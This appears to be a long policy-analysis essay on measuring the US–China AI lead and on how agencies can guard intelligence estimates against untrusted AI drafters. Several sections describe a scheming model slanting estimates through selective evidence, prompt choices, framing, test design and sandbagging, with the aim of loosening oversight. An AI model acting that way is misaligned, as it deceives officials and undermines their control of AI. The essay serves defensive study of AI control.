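The shorter lags came from 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 matched models four months older, and V4 Pro matched one five months older. The longer lags came from "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. In that simulation, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best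 models at hacking even when it was new. UK AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulations of this kind than narrow tasks. A model may also get stuck in a simulation because it loses track of a long plan, rather than because it can't hack.

| Evidence on V4 Pro | Lag |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek's chosen tests, as CAISI read them | About 2 months |
| DeepSeek's own judgement | 3 to 6 months |
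| UK AISI, narrow hacking tasks | 5 months |
| UK AISI, simulated network attack | More than 7 months |
| CAISI, five subjects | About 8 months |

Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index, found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. It also found that the best open-weight models from any country had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. These figures don't conflict, because they cover different periods and different groups of models, but a hurried reader might take either one as the overall lead.

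The estimated lag also depends on the rule for converting points into months. On Epoch AI's index, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026. GPT-5 had scored 150.0 the previous August, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro 153.5 in November. Kimi K2.6 had therefore beaten a model eight months older but not one five months older, and a straight line between the two American scores gives a lag of seven months. An analyst could defend a lag of five, seven or eight months. The index's uncertainty interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, which is about nine months of progress at the 14 points a year that the best models have been gaining. Some of that uncertainty is probably common to all recent models and would cancel out in a comparison between them.

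### The Kimi K3 tests

Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, did much better in general rankings than at hacking. According to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026), it ranked third in the world in July 2026 on the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models. By mid-September it had dropped to ninth because American companies had released better models, so an estimate based on its July rank would have been out of date.

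The American and British testers, CAISI and UK AISI, examined Kimi K3's hacking ability together that July and reported the main results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives scores to one decimal place for ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can turn 41 known flaws in Chrome into working attacks.

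| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading American models | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 76.2% | 24.4% |
| Average step reached in the 32-step network attack | 17 | 28.5 | 11 |

On ExploitBench, the leading American models gained the ability to run arbitrary code in an average of 20 of the 41 cases, and Kimi K3 in none. But Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, while the best models succeeded in six or seven. A drafter could truthfully write either that Kimi K3 was far behind or that it could carry out an entire network attack by itself, and the two statements would leave readers with very different impressions. If its true success rate were 10 per cent, an attacker who could make 20 independent attempts would have an 88 per cent chance of at least one success. However, one success in ten attempts is consistent with a true rate anywhere from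 under 1 to about 45 per cent.

The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is weaker at hacking than its general ranking would imply. If Moonshot trained the model on Claude's answers, those answers would have included little advanced hacking, because Anthropic blocks such requests. A simpler explanation also fits, which is that Moonshot put less effort into teaching its model to hack.

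The hosting arrangements also limited the testers to a few evaluations. Kimi K3's overall hacking score is based on ExploitBench alone, so UK AISI and CAISI give it a wider margin of error than other models' scores. According to TechInformed, Moonshot has since released the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), so other laboratories can now run the missing tests.

### Whether the gap is widening

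CAISI's May chart shows the US lead over China growing. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* objects that CAISI probably has a political agenda and that the Artificial Analysis index shows a roughly constant gap. The Council on Foreign Relations thought V4 Pro's results were consistent with a US lead of about seven months, which might be growing. UK AISI found the gap shrinking on hacking, where open-weight models had trailed by six to ten months through most of 2025.

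Part of the dispute comes from confusing a gap in points with a gap in months. Suppose China trails by seven months while both countries gain 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index. The gap is about eight points. If both then start gaining 28 points a year, the same seven months becomes about 16 points. The gap in scores has doubled, but China still needs seven months to reach America's current level.

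CAISI's estimate of the lag in months fell over the summer. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June, matched the six-month-old GPT-5.2 overall and the four-month-old Opus 4.6 on hacking. Epoch AI's estimate of the lag for open-weight models rose slightly, from three months in October 2025 to four. Differences this small could easily result from which companies happened to release a model just before the count.

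The autumn evidence conflicts even more. In October, Bloomberg Intelligence said that Chinese models trailed US models by only 3 per cent on the LiveBench benchmark, down from 9 per cent in May, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and an Anthropic model scored 83.4. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, a gap of 28 per cent.

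Stronger American models explain some of that difference, but the two indexes also contain different tests, and Artificial Analysis had recently added some on which Chinese models do worse. Percentages are also a bad measure of a lead. Caixin Global (2026) reported a gap of 2.7 per cent from Stanford's AI Index in April, weeks before CAISI announced its estimate of eight months, and both could be right. Tom's Hardware's estimate of up to nine months is partly a forecast of the effects of tighter chip controls and better defences against distillation. It cites Epoch AI for a measured lag of six to seven months between Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's Opus 5.5.

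This evidence suggests that the best public Chinese models were about six to eight months behind in general ability for much of 2026, and that their lag in hacking had shrunk by the summer. Whether the general lag has grown since then is unclear.

### Where a slant could enter the testing

Apart from the choice of tests, the decision that leaves the most room for slant is how hard to try to get good work out of a model. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, it used short instructions, recommended by Z.ai, that ask for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. CAISI found that scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without them. A scheming model that helped to run the tests could leave out such instructions and plausibly argue that every model should get the same prompt.

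Budgets raise a similar problem. UK AISI allowed each model 100 million tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write) per attempted network attack, which cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. Giving models equal tokens is a sensible way to compare their ability, but a hacker with $85 could make about 70 attempts with V4 Pro. The institute also made no special effort to get the most out of the open-weight models, and thinks its results slightly understate what those models can do.

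Safeguards can also affect how strong American models look. In the ability tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, the testers switched off the American models' outer safeguards, which would have blocked some hacking tasks. This is the right choice for measuring what the models can do. With the safeguards on, refusals would have counted as failures and the American lead in hacking would have looked smaller, as it would to an ordinary user.

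Evaluators check their set-up by trying to reproduce the developer's published scores. CAISI did this for V4 Pro on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Reproducing a score on that test is good evidence that the model was running properly, but weaker evidence that the tools and budget suited it on long tasks, where they probably matter most. Even the same test can give somewhat different scores. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 per cent on ExploitBench in CAISI's early July report and 24.4 per cent in the joint report two weeks later.

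AI graders have had less influence on these estimates, because a program can check a numerical answer or run the code a model wrote. In the GLM-5.2 report, an AI model marked FrontierScience, which counts for half of the science score. If science is a fifth of the total, a grader that unfairly took ten points off a Chinese model on that test would lower the model's overall average by one point. The danger would be larger for work with no single right answer, such as research plans, where an evaluator might have only an AI grader's opinion. The experiments on self-preference showed that the marks a model gives can depend on which company's AI it thinks it is.

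A model might also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Fangcun AI, a Chinese safety group, found that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash often seemed to recognise evaluations, according to Geo News' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). Fangcun studied the model's conduct rather than its ability, and nobody has shown that DeepSeek's models hide what they can do. But a developer that wanted to look weak could train a model to fail well-known tests, and a low score would then not prove low ability.

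Outsiders can repeat much of this work. V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 are available to download, most of the tests are public, and CAISI has published its formula and most of its settings. A laboratory with enough chips could rerun the public tests and refit the scale. But it could not use PortBench, which CAISI keeps private, and it would need the companies' help to switch off the American models' safeguards.

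Private tests are the hardest for a Chinese developer to train for, but also the hardest for anyone else to check. The estimate that V4 Pro lags by eight months depends heavily on them. A reviewer who suspected a slant would want a second organisation, preferably one using different AI models, to run the private tests from the beginning. The joint work on Kimi K3 is a step towards that, but two agencies that share a report are less independent than two that compare results only at the end.

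### Unreleased models

All these comparisons cover models that the evaluators could access. Decisions about a race may depend more on what each country has kept inside its laboratories.

Suppose the public lead is L months, American companies hold back their best models for A months before release, and Chinese developers hold back theirs for C months. The real lead between the laboratories is then L + A − C months. With a public lead of eight months, an American delay of three and a Chinese delay of one, the real lead is ten months. If a secret Chinese project has been holding back a model for nine months, the real lead is only two months.

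The American government can ask its own companies about A, and OpenAI was openly holding back models in November. C is much harder to learn, and no outside laboratory can measure it by testing. Chinese companies compete for customers, so they have reason to release good models quickly, which suggests C is small for them. Their behaviour is a poor guide to a state project with no customers. Estimates of how many chips a rival has help a little, since a secret model far ahead of the public ones would probably need a lot of computing power.

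Late releases are ambiguous as well, because from outside, a model that a company can't finish looks much like a finished one that it is keeping secret. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reported that Z.ai had delayed models because it had less access to advanced chips. An AI system drafting an estimate could favour either explanation for a delay.

Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* (December 2026) that many Americans still fear China has a secret advantage that tests miss, even though evaluations consistently put China months behind. They point to its electricity, its data and the researchers returning from America. Qian thinks these are weak reasons to expect a sudden advance. China generates about twice as much electricity as America, for example, but it doesn't have enough advanced chips to use it on. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American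 institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

A scheming AI could exploit this fear without changing any test scores. Its draft could report the eight-month public lead accurately, then add a paragraph on Chinese power stations and returning scientists, and conclude that the true gap "may be much smaller". To test that conclusion, a reviewer should ask what evidence there is of an unreleased model, and how the draft would have read if no such model existed.

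## Judging what a rival intends

Analysts can count a rival's chips and test its released models, but they have to infer its intentions from speeches, plans, budgets and informants. Leaders make speeches for an audience, which may include foreign analysts. Government plans mix firm orders with hopes. A budget shows how much a government spends on chips but not what it wants them for. An informant may accurately report what a minister said, but the minister may have been lying or the leader may not have decided yet. The informant may also be a controlled source, someone who secretly works for the other side and passes on what that side wants analysts to believe.

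Intentions can also change much faster than chip supplies. A chip factory takes years to build, but a leader can decide in an afternoon to start a secret project, so an accurate estimate of intentions may be out of date by the time the president reads it.

Most of the evidence also fits more than one reading. Suppose an analyst sees a 50 per cent chance that China is racing to build AGI and a 50 per cent chance that it mainly wants useful AI throughout its economy. A large new subsidy for chips is likely in both cases, say 90 per cent likely in the first and 80 per cent in the second, so news of it should raise the probability of a race from 50 per cent to only 53. A hidden data centre with no customers might be 30 per cent likely in the first case and 3 per cent in the second, so finding one should raise the probability from 50 per cent to 91.

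Ten independent pieces of evidence as weak as the subsidy would together raise the probability to 76 per cent. Ten passages from one government plan are not independent, so a model that listed them all could make a weak case look strong.

### The dispute over China's aims

In its threat assessment, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (2025) judged that China "almost certainly" has a national strategy to displace the United States as "the world's most influential AI power by 2030". A year later, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) wrote that China "aims to displace the U.S. as the global AI leader by 2030".

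A hurried reader could miss two differences between the sentences. The earlier sentence says "almost certainly", which means at least 95 per cent under the American rules for analytic writing, while the 2026 sentence gives no probability. The 2026 sentence also replaces "most influential" with "leader", although a country could gain great influence by supplying cheap models without having the best ones. Someone may have made these changes only to save space. Neither passage mentions AGI, and the next sentence in the 2026 assessment is about China spreading AI at home and abroad, which people on the other side of the dispute would cite in support of their view.

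CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026) takes a darker view, arguing that the Chinese Communist Party treats AI as an instrument of "political control, economic dominance, and great-power competition". It bases this argument largely on the party's power over Chinese companies. But much of the report's case would hold even if the party's aims were milder. If foreign users came to depend on cheap Chinese models, Beijing would gain leverage whether or not anyone there had planned it, and CNAS recommends judging Chinese systems by what they can do.

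Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers' goal "is not to achieve AGI" but to use AI to improve many industries and services. Chan (2026) pointed to national programmes for AI in factories, hospitals and schools, to free models that developers anywhere can adapt, and to heavy investment in robots. He also compared Alibaba's plan to invest over $53 billion in AI in three years (about $18 billion a year) with four American companies' plans to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone (an average of more than $160 billion each). Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* makes a similar case, but Chan works at Brookings, so an analyst shouldn't count it as independent confirmation.

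The main weakness in this argument is that China is short of advanced chips, and a government that badly wanted AGI but couldn't get the chips would also push for efficient models and practical uses. Chan acknowledges that the shortage of chips and capital explains part of the pattern, and that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about achieving AGI. China's use of a large new supply of chips would be better evidence of its intentions. If most of them went to a few enormous training runs, Chan's reading would look less likely.

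The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* takes a view between the two, arguing that Beijing is combining the pursuit of AGI with the spread of practical AI and so doesn't need to choose. This is plausible but hard to refute, because almost any Chinese spending on AI would fit it.

The dispute has already affected policy advice. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. One of its members, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". Critics found that the commission's 793-page report mentioned AGI only where it recommended that America race to acquire it, and gave no evidence that China was racing. They also found elementary mistakes, such as describing OpenAI as a model.

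The mistakes don't prove Helberg wrong, and a secret Chinese programme might leave no public trace. But a commission that asks for a crash programme to match a rival's ought to give some reason to think the rival's programme exists. Some who doubted that China was racing also feared that an American race would lead China to start.

Part of the disagreement comes from asking different questions. Public evidence strongly supports the view that China wants to lead the world in AI. But there is little public evidence that the Chinese government is racing to build AGI, and spreading AI through the economy looks much more like its main policy. A model could slant an estimate just by answering the question about AI leadership when an official had asked about AGI.

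### One plan, two readings

China's 15th Five-Year Plan, which the national legislature adopted in March 2026, sets priorities up to 2030. Its one short clause on general AI calls for exploring development paths for *tongyong rengong zhineng*. *Rengong zhineng* means artificial intelligence, and *tongyong* means general or general-purpose.

Translators have to choose between "AGI", which in English suggests a human-level machine, and "general-purpose AI", which suggests a versatile tool. The examples below come from Euclera's English translation of the plan, the experts in DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), and a translator's note by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, on a related Chinese policy.

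| Chinese term | Milder English | More alarming English |
|---|---|---|
| *tongyong rengong zhineng* | General-purpose AI (Costigan, in DigiChina) | Artificial general intelligence (Triolo, in DigiChina) |
| *qiangguo* | Strong nation (Euclera, on energy) | Superpower (Danowski, in DigiChina, on cyberspace) |
| *anquan* | Safety (CSET) | Security (CSET) |

CSET's translators choose whether to translate the Chinese word *anquan* as "safety", "security" or both. Their choice could affect how an American reader judges China's interest in a treaty, because rules on "AI safety" suggest a shared concern about accidents, while rules on "AI security" suggest state control. The translation "plan" is also uncertain. According to the Tony Blair Institute's *What to Expect From China's New Five-Year Plan*, the Chinese government replaced its word for "plan" in 2006 with one closer to guidance, but translators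 kept the same English word.

Small additions also matter. In Euclera's version, China is "actively exploring pathways towards general AI", but the Chinese sentence quoted in *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, a post on the forum LessWrong, contains no word for "actively". The post's headline goes further, turning "explore" into a declaration. One commenter warned against drawing such a conclusion from a machine translation.

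AI models already translate this kind of text. In *China's 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, a bilingual edition produced with an AI model, a passage on highways refers to "breakthroughs into Tibet and out of Xinjiang", which sounds like a military advance. The Chinese phrase describes routes that lead out of Xinjiang and into Tibet, and Euclera calls the same roads trunk corridors. The mistake is almost certainly innocent, and anyone who reads Chinese can catch it because the original is printed alongside. An analyst who received only the English would find it harder to catch.

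Selection leaves even more room for a slant. Here are two summaries that a model could write from Euclera's translation:

In its new plan, China seeks a dominant position in technology. It orders unconventional measures to achieve decisive breakthroughs in chips, considers ultra-large computing clusters, and is exploring paths to general AI.

> China's new plan calls for using AI in factories, clinics and schools. It also aims to cut computing costs for small firms, manage risks throughout an AI system's life, and help countries write common rules. The plan discusses general AI in half a sentence.

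Every statement in both summaries has support in the translation, so a reviewer would have to ask what was missing.

The context an analyst needs may lie outside the plan. Martin Chorzempa, another of the DigiChina experts, notes that the plan uses military metaphors such as "storm heavily fortified positions", but also that America's AI plan calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". An analyst who saw only the Chinese phrases might take them as signs of unusual aggression. A Chinese analyst who saw only the American phrase could make the same mistake.

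Even a count can mislead. Chorzempa found 52 mentions of AI in the new plan and six in the previous one, while AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) found 30 in the new one. The two counts may cover different terms or different versions of the plan. AI clearly became more prominent by either count, but a drafter who wanted the increase to look dramatic would choose 52.

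People also disagree about why the clause on general AI is so short. AI Safety in China takes it as a sign that Beijing is focused on nearer-term uses. Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* suggests that officials may not want to tie national strategy to a disputed concept, or may doubt that today's methods are the only route to AGI. The LessWrong post concludes that the drafters probably don't understand AGI. A government with a secret programme would also keep the clause short, so the clause's length is poor evidence for any of these views.

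The clause may not be the plan's only reference to AGI. Johanna Costigan calls it the closest the plan comes to mentioning AGI, but Euclera's translation includes a goal to "build a brain-inspired general intelligence system" in a list of brain science research. This might be a modest laboratory project, but an analyst should at least see it, and a model that searched only the passages on AI would miss it.

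The same choices arise when a model selects commentary for an analyst. Janes, a defence publisher, stresses the plan's shift towards "intelligentised" warfare. The German Marshall Fund's *China’s Next Technology Push* stresses the spread of AI through the economy. The Strategist's *China’s plan to scale its way to AI dominance* covers much the same economic policy, but its headline suggests the supremacy view. If a model ranked Janes first and the German Marshall Fund far down the list, the analyst might form a firm opinion before reading the plan.

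Summaries can also merge separate facts. Chan calls China's drive to make its own chips "Manhattan Project-like", and the commission used the same comparison for its proposed American AGI programme. A careless summary could combine the two into a Chinese Manhattan Project for AGI, which neither described.

### Would China keep an AI agreement?

Whether China would keep an agreement to limit AI is a separate question. A government that wants to lead the world in AI might still keep a treaty it finds useful, and one that cares only about factories might break a limit that hurts them. The question has become more practical since the Beijing summit in May 2026. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* reports that the summit put AI and chips at the centre of American diplomacy with China.

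In 2025 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence judged that Chinese leaders seek to reduce tension with America when they believe it benefits China and "buys time to strengthen its position". That may well be true, but it has a serious flaw as a guide to a treaty, because analysts could read a refusal to sign as hostility and a signature as an attempt to buy time. To make the judgement testable, they would have to write down beforehand what a government that was only buying time would do differently.

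The agencies' assessments of China's promises on fentanyl, a powerful synthetic opioid, are a useful comparison. In March 2025, The Sun Malaysia reported, the CIA's director told senators that China had made only "intermittent" efforts to stop the chemicals used to make it. In that month's threat assessment, the agencies wrote that China would probably struggle to control the companies and criminals involved without more law enforcement. The director's comment suggests that China was unwilling to do more, but the assessment leaves open the possibility that it was unable to.

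After Trump met Chinese president Xi Jinping in October 2025, China agreed to halt the flow of these chemicals to North America. It then warned its companies and began requiring export licences for some of the chemicals. By March 2026 the U.S. Intelligence Community saw "noticeable improvement", but China and India were still the main sources, and traffickers were evading controls with mislabelled shipments and unregulated chemicals.

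American deaths from synthetic opioids fell by nearly 30 per cent in the year to September 2025. A drafter who put that figure next to China's promise would imply that the promise had worked, even though those 12 months ended before Trump and Xi met.

It would also be hard to tell weak enforcement from bad faith under an AI agreement. The Chinese government might not know if a company secretly exceeded a limit on computing power, but it probably would know if the army did, and the two data centres might look identical from a satellite. The comparison with fentanyl also has limits, because China loses little by restricting a few chemicals but could lose a great deal by giving up an advantage in AI. A good record on restricting those chemicals is therefore only weak evidence of how China would treat limits on AI.

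The most useful evidence would be behaviour that is easy for a government that means to comply but would seriously hinder one that means to cheat.

| Evidence | What it could tell analysts | How it could mislead them |
|---|---|---|
| Speeches in favour of AI safety | Very little, since a cheat would make them too | Analysts may mistake politeness for commitment |
| Domestic rules that match the agreement | Officials have taken a first practical step | Nobody may enforce the rules |
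| Punishment of an important company for a breach | The government will accept a real cost | The company may have been out of favour anyway |
| Inspections at short notice, at sites the other side chooses | A cheat would run a serious risk of exposure | Secret sites may be missing from the list |
| Private orders to officials | What leaders want when they expect no foreign audience | A controlled source may have supplied them |

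The new Five-Year Plan contains some of the weaker kinds of evidence of intent. It calls for managing AI risks and promotes a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. A government might set up such a body because it wants binding limits on AI or because it wants more influence over other countries' rules.

The weight analysts should give a clean record also depends on how likely they were to catch cheating. Suppose they think there is a 60 per cent chance that China is complying, and then see no sign of a breach for a year. Their estimate should rise to 68 per cent if they had a 30 per cent chance of catching any cheating, and to 94 per cent if they had a 90 per cent chance. A model could describe the same year as "no evidence of cheating" or "compliance remains unconfirmed". Both descriptions would be accurate, but neither would help an official who didn't know the detection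 rate, which depends on how well inspectors can monitor chips and data centres.

China's willingness to comply would also depend on what it believed about America. According to the 2025 assessment, Beijing is deeply suspicious of American intentions and sees American measures as part of a campaign to contain it. If Chinese leaders expected America to cheat, they might cheat first. A good estimate would therefore state its conditions, as in "China would probably keep the limit as long as it believed America was doing so." American officials could act on that by making their own compliance easier to see. A model could defensibly shorten the sentence to "China would probably cheat if it doubted America", but a president might remember only "China would probably cheat".

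## Ranking the estimates by the harm a slant could do

An agency that kept AI models away from every estimate would lose most of their benefits, so it has to choose its protected topics, the questions on which it restricts untrusted models. It can base the choice on leverage, the expected harm that a slant in one estimate could do:

Leverage = rise in the chance of a wrong decision × cost of that decision × chance that nobody notices the slant in time

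"In time" means before the decision becomes hard to reverse. If analysts find the error only a year after it led to an attack, the slant counts as unnoticed.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A government will loosen its oversight of AI companies if the estimated lead over China falls below four months. The true lead is seven months, so loosening would be a mistake.

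Honest analysts wouldn't always arrive at seven months, because they might see different evidence or choose different tests. Suppose their estimates follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of seven months and a standard deviation of two. About two-thirds of the estimates would fall between five and nine months, and about 7 per cent would fall below four. If a model takes two months off every estimate, the mean drops to five and the chance of a result below four rises to about 31 per cent. The slant has raised the chance of a wrong decision by 24 percentage points.

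Suppose the harm from wrongly loosening oversight is 40, on a scale where 100 is the worst outcome officials consider possible, such as permanently losing control of advanced AI. If there is a 50 per cent chance that nobody notices the slant in time, the leverage is 0.24 × 40 × 0.5, or 4.8.

If the standard deviation is only half a month, the same slant raises the chance of loosening from almost zero to about 2 per cent. Reviewers would also be more likely to notice it, because a two-month error would be four standard deviations. If the slant has a 20 per cent chance of escaping notice, the leverage is about 0.2.

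It would be a mistake to conclude that precise estimates are always safer. If the true lead is five months, a two-month slant moves a precise estimate from just above the threshold to just below it, and almost guarantees the wrong decision:

| True lead | Standard deviation | Chance of loosening, honest | Chance of loosening, slanted | Chance slant goes unnoticed | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
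| 7 months | 2 months | 7% | 31% | 50% | 4.8 |
| 7 months | 0.5 months | Almost 0% | 2% | 20% | 0.2 |
| 5 months | 2 months | 31% | 69% | 50% | 7.7 |
| 5 months | 0.5 months | 2% | 98% | 20% | 7.6 |

Leverage also depends on the size of the slant. In the first case, a four-month slant would raise the chance of loosening to 69 per cent, but if only a tenth of slants that large escaped notice, the leverage would be 2.5. A one-month slant that escaped notice 70 per cent of the time would have a leverage of 2.6. An agency should calculate the leverage for several sizes and use the highest, since a competent schemer would presumably choose the size with the most leverage.

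### Five estimates compared

The next table applies the formula to five estimates that an American agency might make about China. The scores are again invented, and others could reasonably choose different ones. The row on model capability uses the first case above.

| Estimate | Wrong decision | Rise in its chance (points) | Cost | Unnoticed | Leverage | Main reason for the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
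| 1. How safe American AI is compared with China's | Rushing to deploy an American AI that is misaligned | 15 | 100 | 80% | 12.0 | Tests can't rule out scheming, and the model may be judging itself |
| 2. China's intentions | Starting a crash programme, or attacking a Chinese project, to win a race that China isn't running | 20 | 70 | 70% | 9.8 | Most of the evidence fits more than one reading |
| 3. Whether China would keep an agreement | Rejecting a treaty that China would have kept | 20 | 50 | 70% | 7.0 | If nobody signs, nobody learns whether China would have complied |
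| 4. Model capability | Loosening oversight because the lead looks short | 24 | 40 | 50% | 4.8 | Outsiders can rerun tests on released models but not on secret ones |
| 5. Compute | Dropping export controls that were working | 25 | 15 | 50% | 1.9 | Officials can restore the controls, though China keeps the chips it has bought |

The comparison of safety comes first partly because of the harm a slant there could do, but a better reason doesn't depend on the scores. If the American model helping to write the comparison is scheming, at least one American AI is misaligned. A reassuring answer about American AI would therefore be wrong in exactly the cases the agency is trying to guard against. This reasoning doesn't extend to the chip estimate, because a scheming model might have no reason to dispute an accurate count.

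Officials may also rely on this comparison without asking for it. Someone who accepts that advanced AI is dangerous can still favour a race if they believe American AI is safer than Chinese AI, because a Chinese victory then looks like the greater danger. A model could encourage that belief by listing real faults in Chinese models and treating similar faults in American ones as solved.

The compute estimate probably deserves more attention than its last place suggests, because the other estimates draw on it. A hidden data centre, for example, would be evidence about China's intentions and about whether it was keeping an agreement. If a slant in one estimate could affect several decisions, the agency should score the harm to each decision separately and add the scores, as long as the harms don't overlap.

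The order also depends on the assumptions. Each row below changes one score and leaves the other four estimates unchanged.

| Changed assumption | Estimate affected | New leverage | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lead depends mostly on unreleased models, so 90% of slants go unnoticed | Model capability | 8.7 | 3rd |
| The same, and the true lead is five months | Model capability | 13.8 | 1st |
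| Nobody is negotiating a treaty, so a slant adds only 2 points | Keeping an agreement | 0.7 | 5th |
| Officials would attack if they thought China had a secret data centre, so the cost is 70 | Compute | 8.8 | 3rd |
| Good human sources expose most slants, so 30% go unnoticed | Intentions | 4.2 | 4th |
| A misaligned AI could do only limited damage, so the cost is 30 | Comparative safety | 3.6 | 4th |

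An agency should score its topics again whenever officials take up a new decision or an estimate moves close to a threshold, because an agency that ranked them only once would soon be protecting the wrong ones. People should choose the scores, since an untrusted model could use them to leave its preferred topic unprotected.

Leverage also leaves out how likely a model is to slant an estimate. To decide which estimates to protect, an agency has to multiply leverage by that probability and compare the result with the harm from doing without the model, such as slower work and missed documents. Suppose the probability is 1 per cent for every topic and the harm from doing without the model is 0.05 on the same scale. Multiplying leverage by 1 per cent then makes comparative safety (0.12), intentions (0.098) and agreements (0.07) worth protecting, while model capability (0.048) falls just short.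 At 5 per cent all five topics are worth protecting, and at 0.3 per cent none is.

Nobody knows the true probability of a slant, and it may differ by topic. Almost any misaligned system that wanted to keep running would have some reason to make itself look safe, but its interest in Chinese chips would depend on more specific aims. This is another reason to rank the safety comparison high.

### What a biased adviser can credibly say

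The scores assume that officials take an estimate at face value. Officials who expected a slant could discount it, and economists have studied how far that helps. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gives the classic model. An adviser knows the truth, can say anything without penalty, and wants the reader to take a somewhat different action from the one that would be best for the reader. The reader knows about this bias and allows for it.

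Suppose America's lead is equally likely to be anything from zero to 12 months, and the adviser wants officials to act as if it were one month shorter than it is. If officials believed exact figures, an adviser who knew the lead was eight months would report seven. Officials would learn to add a month, so the adviser would report six, and soon officials could infer nothing from exact figures.

The adviser can still credibly make a vaguer statement. In the most informative equilibrium (a set of strategies that neither side would gain by changing), it says only whether the lead is above or below eight months. Officials then act on the middle of the stated range, ten months for the high statement and four for the low one. An adviser who knows that the lead is exactly eight months wants officials to act on seven, which is three months from either, so it is indifferent between the two statements.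 It prefers the low statement if the lead is shorter and the high statement if the lead is longer, so it has no reason to lie.

A bias of one month therefore reduces a precise number to one of two ranges, four and eight months wide. With a bias of half a month, the adviser could credibly distinguish three ranges: zero to six months, six to ten, and ten to 12. With a bias of three months or more, officials would learn nothing from the adviser. More generally, the adviser reports only which range the truth lies in, and can convey more as its interests approach the reader's.

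Discounting a biased adviser's reports is therefore a poor substitute for having an unbiased adviser. Agency officials who know the bias may avoid being fooled on average, but they still lose information they needed. *Signaling Games* (2007) explains that there is always an equilibrium in which the reader ignores the adviser completely, even if the two want the same thing. An agency that dismissed everything its models wrote would be in roughly that position.

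A slanted model's rankings may be more reliable than its estimates of absolute levels. The same survey describes work by Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which an adviser can credibly report the order of several similar quantities, even when it couldn't credibly report any of them alone. A model known to exaggerate everything about China equally might still give a useful answer on whether Chinese models were stronger at hacking or at science, because ranking one higher would mean ranking the other lower. This wouldn't work if the model had a particular reason to exaggerate hacking.

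### Influence through the choice of evidence

An adviser that can't lie may have even more influence if it decides what evidence to produce. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates this with a prosecutor who wants every defendant convicted. The judge knows that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty and convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor must report the result truthfully but can choose how to investigate.

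Of 100 defendants, the best investigation for the prosecutor incriminates all 30 guilty ones and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge sees that half of those incriminated are guilty, so she convicts all 60, even though she knows that 70 of the 100 are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

The same arithmetic applies to an estimate of the lead. Suppose officials think there is a 30 per cent chance that the lead is under four months, and will loosen oversight if that chance reaches 50 per cent. With perfect evidence, they would loosen 30 per cent of the time and always be right. A model that designed the tests could get them to loosen 60 per cent of the time, half of them wrongly, using only true results. This would raise the chance of wrongly loosening by 30 percentage points, more than the two-month slant did in the worked example.

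Officials can limit the damage by asking for stronger evidence. If they loosened oversight only when they were 75 per cent sure of a short lead, the model could get them to loosen it in at most 40 per cent of cases, including 10 per cent of all cases where loosening was wrong. At 90 per cent, the figures would be about 33 per cent and 3 per cent. Asking for stronger evidence makes sense when wrongly loosening oversight does much more harm than wrongly keeping it.

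The harm a slant could do also depends on how officials act on the estimate. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that an adviser gains when the reader wouldn't already do what it wants and when a small change in belief wouldn't alter the reader's decision. In their example, a prosecutor who chooses which tests to run can risk results that point to innocence, since the judge would have acquitted anyway. A fixed threshold for loosening oversight gives a scheming model the same opportunity. If officials instead adjusted oversight in exact proportion to the stated probability, a model that valued each step of loosening equally would gain nothing on average by choosing the tests.

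The model assumes that the reader sees how the adviser designed the test and learns its true result. That fits a published evaluation plan well, but it poorly describes a language model that makes ten comparisons and puts one in the draft. One might hope that hidden tests would at least make readers suspicious enough to resist.

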